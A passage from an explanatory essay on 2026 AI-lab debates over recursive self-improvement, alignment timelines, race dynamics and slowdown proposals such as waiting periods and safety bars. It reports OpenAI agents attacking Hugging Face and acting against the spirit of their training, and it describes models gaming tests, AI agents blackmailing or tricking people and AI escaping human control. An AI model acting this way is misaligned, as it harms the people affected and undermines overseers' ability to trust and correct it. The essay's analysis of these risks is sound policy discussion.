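OpenAI wrote that these are reasons to develop useful research agents, but that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement should depend on human control and on informed democratic choices.

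### Solving alignment in time

OpenAI's critics mostly agree that alignment is hard. Pachocki describes two ways of training models to behave well, each with a serious weakness. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but this can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents followed a rule against deceiving people to gain access, but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. The other is to use pretraining data to give the model a good character. Later training on very hard goals can undermine this, because the model may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

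Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to soon find a satisfactory theory of how models behave in new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. But the industry partly controls how soon people will need one, since that depends on how fast companies make their models more capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that people would need ten years to solve alignment, and that AI that could escape human control is five years away. If agents double the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, alignment takes five years and the dangerous AI arrives in two and a half, so the solution still comes too late. To solve alignment in time, agents would have to speed up alignment research at least twice as much as capabilities research.

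Automation would still help in this example, because it cuts the shortfall from five years to two and a half. A slowdown of that length would be enough, provided the agents kept working on alignment during it. This is a good argument for Pachocki's preference for both automating alignment research and coordinating to slow development.

Others think the shortfall is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

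### Whether agents will speed up the right research

Agents may well speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability research is easier to score. An alignment method has to keep a much stronger model honest in untested situations, and a good test score may only mean that the model recognised the test. Pachocki says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster. Kahn says many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because alignment might not keep pace, and OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment will.

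The best reply is that much safety work can be scored too. Agents can build simulated attacks, search for weaknesses in a monitoring system or test thousands of misconduct detectors. One commentator quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) had thought a slowdown was pointless until he saw how much agents had sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers he knew. He thought six extra months might now decide how things turn out. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that agents already help with safety research as well as capability research.

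OpenAI can also choose what its agents work on, just as it chose not to prioritise mathematics, but work on alignment can also advance capabilities. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, as an example of alignment progress that came out of general AI research. The same method was key to training the first AI assistants, so it also made the models far more useful. If much alignment research is like this, agents assigned to alignment will speed up capabilities as well.

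Automating alignment research raises a separate problem, because people would be asking a system they can't fully trust to work out how to make its successors trustworthy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers *An Alien Mind* one of the best accounts of the situation from inside a major laboratory, and agrees that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. But he thinks Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers, which Mowshowitz calls the worst possible alignment plan. He considers it especially bad if the AI's own alignment is fragile.

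One answer is to go in small steps. The first automated researchers would be much weaker than the systems that worry people most, and human researchers could test each proposal before using it. Pachocki wants to build up "safety cases" for more and more capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. Going in small steps can work as long as checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it, but a subtle flaw in an alignment experiment can be very hard to spot. The steps would also have to stay small, which is difficult if each new system speeds up work on the next.

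### The charge of circularity

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that they are needed for defence. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. He also expects some to pursue goals of their own and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. AI may also help someone engineer a pathogen. He thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection.

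Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. He also finds it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki wants the industry to slow down.

The argument is circular unless other companies, governments or criminals will have dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does, in which case a defender has good reason to prepare. But every leading laboratory can say the same about its rivals, and if they all act on it, their preparations create much of the threat they are preparing for. OpenAI has also been a source of the danger itself, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own.

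The need for defence is a stronger reason to get current models to defenders quickly than to hurry the next model, which would give attackers new abilities too if it leaked or escaped. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to tighten the security of critical systems with the best models already available. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding.

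The contradiction is easier to resolve, because Pachocki distinguishes between what OpenAI should do while its rivals are racing and what everyone should do together. He says that greatly accelerating the field is not necessarily the right collective choice. OpenAI can hold that view and keep racing, just as a country can keep building weapons while it negotiates a treaty without contradicting itself. The important question is how hard OpenAI is trying to reach a collective agreement.

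### Staying at the frontier

Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research. OpenAI's earlier bet on computing power had a similar aim, to give the company influence over the effects of AGI.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to a standard problem in game theory. A laboratory can pull ahead by continuing if its rivals slow down, and it falls behind by slowing down if they don't. Each laboratory therefore does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

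Recent events suggest that a laboratory can delay briefly without falling behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September despite its two-week pause in the summer. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a laboratory could delay by weeks on its own, but it would probably lose its place if it delayed by a year.

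A company that falls behind might still keep some influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's responsible practices because job candidates and customers value them. He says this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as the flaw in the strategy, because a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race.

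OpenAI is probably right that it would lose influence if it alone stopped automating its research. But the same reasoning leads its rivals to automate faster, which makes the race harder for any of them to influence.

### Power in the hands of a few

Even a perfectly obedient automated researcher could be dangerous. Pachocki warns of "extreme concentration of power" once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

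Very large projects currently need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies used some of this leverage by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Companies take such letters seriously partly because skilled researchers are hard to replace. If agents did most of the research, a company would need fewer people and have less to fear from their objections.

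Some kinds of better alignment could make it easier for an AI agent's operators to seize power. An agent with good goal alignment would help them, because it does what its operators want. One with good value alignment might refuse, but someone still has to choose its values, and for now the companies do.

The June plan partly addresses the problem. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything is "not the future we want", and that people should set the direction and make the trade-offs. That would keep humans in charge, but it doesn't specify how many, so five executives choosing every goal for a data centre full of agents would satisfy it. Altman and Pachocki also say they want power to be widely distributed instead of concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, and propose to achieve this through wide access to AI, open ecosystems and public oversight.

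Wide access to AI models helps people who want to start a business or understand a legal document. It does less to spread control over AI research, because using a finished model doesn't give people control of the system that designs the next one. OpenAI's automated researcher would presumably work inside the company first, on computers that hardly anyone else could afford. Releasing it to everyone would spread power but also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. Public oversight is therefore a more relevant remedy than wide access, but so far it depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

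### Proposals to track or slow automated research

In 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic made several proposals about the pace of automated research.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's shared safety bars (September) | A common safety standard that developers must meet to continue | Slows developers that fall short |
| OpenAI's public tracking (September) | A legal duty to report progress towards RSI | None directly |
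| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | An international effort, with US support, to develop tools for pacing | None yet |
| Amodei's waiting period (November) | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve later ones | A delay of a few months, by current estimates |

Pachocki's safety bars would turn the companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into general requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. In June he and Altman wrote that there should eventually be an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown.

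A safety bar would let a company continue if it showed it had solved its safety problems. But someone has to decide what evidence is enough, and nobody can yet measure alignment well. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which should be easier to measure. Such a limit would also prevent the shift to other models that OpenAI saw in August.

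Voluntary slowdowns can start without a law, but they face a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

Governments could use public tracking to tell when a slowdown was needed, and it would be harder for a company to hide a sudden acceleration, but tracking would not slow anyone down by itself. The law would have to specify what to measure for this to work, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently publish figures that are hard to compare. OpenAI has said it will keep reporting on its progress even if no law requires it.

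The July letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It too stops short of asking for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Pachocki, Chen, Jain and Amodei, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the evening of its publication.

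Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was small or very large, and said such a bridge would be closed immediately. His criticism is fair if the danger is as great and as near as he thinks. But the mild wording let people who disagree about the danger sign, and the tools will take time to build whoever is right.

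### How much a waiting period would delay

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. His November essay proposed that a company that trains a model significantly more capable than existing ones should have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

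Under Anthropic's version, safety and security researchers can use the new model immediately. This gives alignment researchers a head start, which addresses the worry that agents will speed up capability research more than alignment research. But the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would count as alignment, but the company could still use the results to make a more capable product.

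Two analyses have estimated how much a waiting period would delay AI milestones, both using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

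| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. A single delay in training has even less effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true delay is somewhat longer.

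All these estimates depend on the same uncertain model, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland's figures also assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, but a company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of modest upgrades, none of which counted as significantly more capable. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, less than the year or two that Amodei, in his September essay, had hoped pacing might gain.

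Critics who want a full stop consider this far too little. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After the details appeared, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

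Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. A few extra months at the right time could be valuable if he is right about safety, but if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a waiting period is mainly useful as practice for a longer one.

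### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported for Axios on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the Axios column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance by keeping out competitors. Sacks had made a similar accusation in September, suggesting that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" to draw attention to AI risk, according to Hallas (2026) in *David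 Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Some people who don't share Sacks's politics also doubt the companies' sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic proposal was not a genuine call to slow down. He added that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. According to Parekh, Musk did endorse Amodei's September essay within hours, but endorsing an essay doesn't require anyone to stop a training run.

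Amodei's plan does contain several things that a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period would also slow the leader most, since a competitor that was still catching up could use its new model for research immediately.

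Sacks's objection is stronger against the rest of the plan, which includes mandatory audits and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic already works with such evaluators and can easily afford them. A smaller company would have to start paying for them just as it came close enough to compete.
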